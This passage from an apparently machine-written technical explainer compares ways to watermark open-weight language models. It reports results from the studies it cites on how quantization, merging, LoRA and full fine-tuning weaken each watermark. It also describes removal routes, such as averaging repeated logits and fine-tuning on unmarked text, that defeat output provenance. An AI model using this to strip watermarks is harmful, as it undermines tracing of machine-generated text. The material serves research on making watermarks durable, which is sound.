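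The conjecture is related to the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a fully connected group of points in a random network. Efficient algorithms can find the group when it has at least about √n of the n points, and researchers conjecture that they can't find much smaller ones. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) gives an improved algorithm for a harder version, but the group must still have about √(n log n) points. The conjecture appears to be open in late 2026. In October, OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as the basis for many claims about which problems are hard. That hypothesis is about the hardest cases of a logic problem, whereas planted clique is about typical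 random networks, so refuting the hypothesis doesn't settle the planted clique conjecture.

Even if k-BPC is true, an attacker doesn't need to learn the pattern to remove the watermark. The pattern contains almost no information about the noise that the detector looks for. An attacker who could get the logits for the same context many times, with a new perturbation each time, could average them to weaken both the noise and the pattern. Averaging a hundred repetitions would cut the perturbation to a tenth. In August 2025 Abdalla and Vershynin claimed that any algorithm that tries to remove the watermark must solve the hard problem. Their October version limits the claim to algorithms that try to remove it by learning the key.

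Ordinary open weights couldn't produce this watermark on their own. Fixed weights give the same logits whenever they receive the same context, so separate code would have to add the changing perturbations, and a user could delete that code. Weights can learn a perturbation that depends on the context, as Gu and colleagues' distilled models did with some success, but nobody has proved that such a watermark is unremovable.

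## What fine-tuning, merging and quantization do to the watermark

Most people who change an open-weight model fine-tune it on their own data, merge it with another model or quantize it to fit on a smaller machine, without trying to remove a watermark. The proofs don't cover fine-tuning. The theorem about text assumes that only the output biases change, but fine-tuning can change every weight. The proofs also assume that an attacker can't learn about the original model from fresh human text, which fine-tuning brings in.

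Training on unmarked text makes much the same correction as the frequency-matching attack described earlier. It lowers the logits of tokens that the marked model predicts too often and raises the others, so it works against the watermark even when no one intends to remove it.

An experiment by Xue and colleagues supports this explanation. They started with a Llama 3 8B model that had learned a green-list watermark. Fine-tuning it on ordinary text made the watermark very hard to detect, but fine-tuning it on text that carried the watermark preserved it.

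### Durability tests on the bias watermark

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama 2 7B with ε = 0.6, changed the model in various ways and had each version write 100 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each. The table shows how many the detector flagged at a 5% false positive rate. For comparison, it includes a distilled green-list watermark of the kind Gu and colleagues trained.

| Change to the model | Bias watermark detected | Perplexity with bias watermark | Distilled green list detected |
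|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 7.5 | 99% |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 98–99% | 7.7–8.6 | 98–99% |
| Merge with unmarked model, t = 0.5 | 93% | 7.5 | 50% |
| Merge with unmarked model, t = 0.7 | 83% | 6.7 | 17% |
| Merge with unmarked model, t = 0.9 | 35% | 6.8 | 4% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 94% | 7.3 | 76% |
| LoRA on web text, 2,500 steps | 62% | 7.4 | 52% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 7.1 | 35% |
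| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 7.0 | 22% |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 95% | 7.0 | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 67% | 6.4 | 75% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 5.9 | 55% |

Each figure is based on 100 passages, so differences of less than ten points mean little. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the 5% false positive rate too high for most practical uses, but chose it because the existing weight-level watermarks were too weak for a stricter test.

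Quantization did not harm the watermark. Common methods compress the large weight matrices and usually leave bias terms alone. Even rounding the biases to 16 evenly spaced values would add errors of only about 0.1 to the key numbers, which have a typical size of 0.6, and those errors would be unrelated to the key.

The bias watermark also did well when the watermarked model was merged with the unmarked one. The two models differ only in their output biases, which are zero in the unmarked model, so merging just shrinks the key. This test used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which multiplies the key by sin((1 − t) × 90°), where t is the weight given to the unmarked model. That leaves 71% of each key number at t = 0.5 and 16% at t = 0.9. Plain averaging would leave 50% and 10%, so the watermark would fade somewhat sooner.

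Merging with the unmarked original is a harsher test of the watermark than most real merges would be. If the developer never releases the original, people will mostly merge models that descend from the marked one, and these would all start with the same biases.

Full fine-tuning on web text damaged the watermark far more. After 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, the detector flagged only 24% of passages, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

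The model didn't show the loss of quality that Christ and colleagues' theorem predicts when an attacker succeeds. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 7.5 to 7.1. The merged models with the faintest watermarks had a perplexity of 6.7–6.8, so marking had probably raised it by about 0.7, and fine-tuning reversed roughly half of that increase. Perplexity is a crude measure, though, and a model fine-tuned on web pages may just write more predictable prose. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an attacker with less information, but it shows how little protection the theorem gives against routine use.

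### Why LoRA leaves the bias alone

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to selected layers. Gloaguen and colleagues added these matrices only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. This left the output biases unchanged, which helps explain why detection was still 94% after 500 steps.

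By 2,500 steps it had fallen to 62%. Since the biases hadn't changed, the other layers must have learned to offset them.

Something similar probably happened in full fine-tuning. At the step size in these tests, 2,500 steps of the standard optimiser could move a typical output bias by at most about 0.025, a small fraction of 0.6. But each logit also depends on thousands of other weights, and small changes in them can add up to a large shift. If so, WeightDetect would still flag the fine-tuned model, with nearly the full score, even though the model's text had lost most of the watermark. This would help only a developer who could obtain the suspect weights.

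The results for models fine-tuned on mathematics look better partly because the test passages were still news. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested these models' answers to mathematics questions, none of the watermarks was durable, probably in part because such answers have low entropy. People who fine-tune a model for a task will mostly use it for that task, so the news results probably overstate how much of the model's output a developer could recognise.

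### Adding noise to existing weights

GaussMark (Block et al., 2025) needs no extra bias layer because it adds normally distributed noise to existing weights, typically those in one large matrix.

According to *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), the detector calculates how each watermarked weight would have to change from its value in the original model to make the passage more likely, then scores how well these changes line up with the secret noise. For text written without knowledge of the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so the developer can set the false positive rate exactly. Applied to output biases, the same calculation would add up the key numbers of all the tokens in the text and subtract the total expected under the original model.

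One disadvantage of GaussMark is that the developer must search for a suitable layer and noise level. It also wasn't consistently more durable than the bias watermark. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, GaussMark was detectable in 48% of passages after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, twice the share for the bias watermark. But after an equal merge, it was detectable in only 68% of passages, compared with 93% for the bias watermark.

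MarkTune starts with a weak GaussMark watermark and trains the model further, using the detector's score as a reward. To protect quality, it keeps the model close to human text or to a stronger model, since staying close to the original would limit the watermark. On 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, this raised the detection rate from GaussMark's 71% to 98% at a 1% false positive rate, with almost no change in perplexity. Under LoRA fine-tuning, MarkTune's watermark weakened about as fast as GaussMark's, but it lasted longer because it started stronger.

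### Making the preference depend on context

The bias watermark favours the same tokens in every context. Bakshi and colleagues point out that people can infer this preference from a model's output and counteract it. OpenStamp makes the preference vary with the context.

It does this by changing the final projection matrix, which turns the network's internal summary of the text so far into logits. The change is a product of three matrices:

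ΔW = G S P

P rearranges the summaries so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. S uses the result to select from 254 green lists, usually blending several. G raises the logits of the tokens on those lists. The developer adds the product of P, S and G to the existing matrix, leaving no separate layer to switch off. Bakshi and colleagues also tried replacing the whole projection matrix and training a new one. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Like the bias watermark, OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original weights private.

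The detector compares each token's probability under the marked and original models and averages the logarithms of the ratios. For the bias watermark, the same comparison would give a token with key number Δᵢ the score

Δᵢ − log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

where the pⱼ are the original model's probabilities. A comma that was certain to come next would score zero, whatever its key number. TextDetect can't make this adjustment because it doesn't run the model.

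The choice of detector affects how the schemes compare. OpenStamp's lead on news text reported earlier, at least 99.9% against about 87%, was measured using TextDetect for the bias watermark. When Bakshi and colleagues applied OpenStamp's detector to text with a stronger bias watermark (ε = 0.8), detection rose from about 97% to 100% at a 0.1% false positive rate. On Python code from Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp reached 92% and the bias watermark 72%, but a green-list sampler rose from 49% to 92% on the same kind of code with little more than a change of detector. Much of OpenStamp's lead may therefore come from its detector, which a developer could also use with the bias watermark, though this would require running both models.

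OpenStamp's lead on paraphrased text seems to come more from the watermark itself. Without P, its detection rate on paraphrased passages from Llama 2 7B fell from 91% to 76%, close to the bias watermark's 72%. Matching green lists to meaning helps because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. Adding P helped less with Mistral 7B, raising the rate from 73% to 79%.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, gave a different result. Bakshi and colleagues used LoRA to tune the marked models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. On news text from Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp was still detectable in 100% of passages and the bias watermark in 97%, at a 1% false positive rate. On answers to instructions, the bias watermark was detectable in 71% and OpenStamp in 70%. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 59% and 45%. The Llama difference is well within the variation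 between runs. The Mistral difference is also uncertain, since the bias watermark's results varied by about 13 points. A lead for the bias watermark would make sense, because instruction tuning changes the network's internal summaries, which OpenStamp uses to choose its lists, while the output biases don't depend on them.

Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA on web text for up to 2,500 steps, this time including an add-on for the final matrix. All the watermarks became harder to detect, but OpenStamp remained more detectable than GaussMark, the bias watermark and the distilled green list.

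### Why the direction of a change matters

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, found that only 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text cut OpenStamp's true positive rate from 94.8% to 28.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 11.6% on Mistral 7B. Quantization to 8 bits and removing 30% of the weights had much smaller effects, leaving the rate between 85.6% and 94.8%.

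These figures appear to conflict with Bakshi and colleagues' results, but the tests were different:

| | Bakshi and colleagues | Shekhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each passage | 200 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Threshold | Set to flag 1% of unmarked human text | Fixed total score of log 100, about 4.6 |
| Text seen in 500 steps of LoRA | About 12 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |
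| Final matrix during LoRA | Trained with an add-on | Frozen |

Shorter passages contain less evidence of the watermark. The fixed threshold guarantees that the detector will flag at most 1% of the original model's text, but it was stricter in practice, with no false positives in 500 passages. Even after fine-tuning, a passage from the marked model outscored one from the original model 97.5% of the time for Llama and 93% of the time for Mistral.

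If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 97.5% corresponds roughly to detecting 67% of 64-token passages at a true 1% false positive rate. If the evidence also grows steadily with length, detection at 200 tokens would be above 99%. For Mistral, the figures are about 41% and 91%. These estimates are probably optimistic, since human text may be harder to separate than the original model's output. Both sets of results can still be right, because fine-tuning weakened the watermark considerably and a strict threshold on short passages turned that into a very large loss of detection.

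Shekhar and colleagues also calculate how much watermark evidence a change to the model can destroy. They measure a change by its span, the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes across tokens, and find the lowest possible average evidence at each step for a given span. The worst change raises the tokens with the least watermark evidence by the full span relative to all the others. With changes of this kind, an average span of only about 0.4 would halve the evidence.

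Real changes had much larger spans but seldom opposed the watermark so directly. Removing 30% of Llama's weights gave an average span of 7.9 and reduced detection only to 90.8%. LoRA's average span was not much larger, at 10.4, yet detection fell to 28.8%. Detection depended on whether the change favoured the tokens that the watermark disfavoured. A simple estimate based on the covariance between the watermark's logit changes and LoRA's predicted that LoRA would reduce the evidence by 0.216 per token, and the measured drop was 0.211.

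Training on human text also systematically pushes against the bias watermark, unlike the random noise in Christ and colleagues' test. The bound also applies to the bias watermark if the detector compares the marked model's probabilities with the original's.

For whole passages, Shekhar and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that the detector will miss a marked text. The limit was 100% in every case they tested, even for the unmodified models, so it gives no practical assurance that the detector will catch marked text.

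### Training the watermark to last

If some directions of change are especially harmful to the watermark, a developer can prepare the model for them. In OpenMark, Xue and colleagues estimate which weight changes would erase the watermark and train the model to withstand them. They also train the detector's pattern together with the model, so that the model can learn it. After 1,500 steps of later fine-tuning, the detector flagged 37% of marked passages at a 5% false positive rate, compared with at most 23% for the earlier methods they tested. They left the bias watermark out of the comparison because of its extra layer.

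Training on more watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning, but only up to a point. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into GPT-2, a small older model, using about nine billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 84%, compared with 73% for the usual, much shorter distillation. But the watermark from a run of just over one billion tokens was more durable than those from the longer runs.

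Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, train a model so that its watermark can better withstand merging. At each training step, they temporarily blend the model with its unwatermarked original and train it so that the blend produces watermarked text. This raised detection after SLERP merges by 25 percentage points on average, at a 1% false positive rate. It made almost no difference when they fine-tuned the model without merging it. When they fine-tuned it on mathematics, the detector flagged about 36% of English passages, compared with 35% for a model trained by ordinary distillation.
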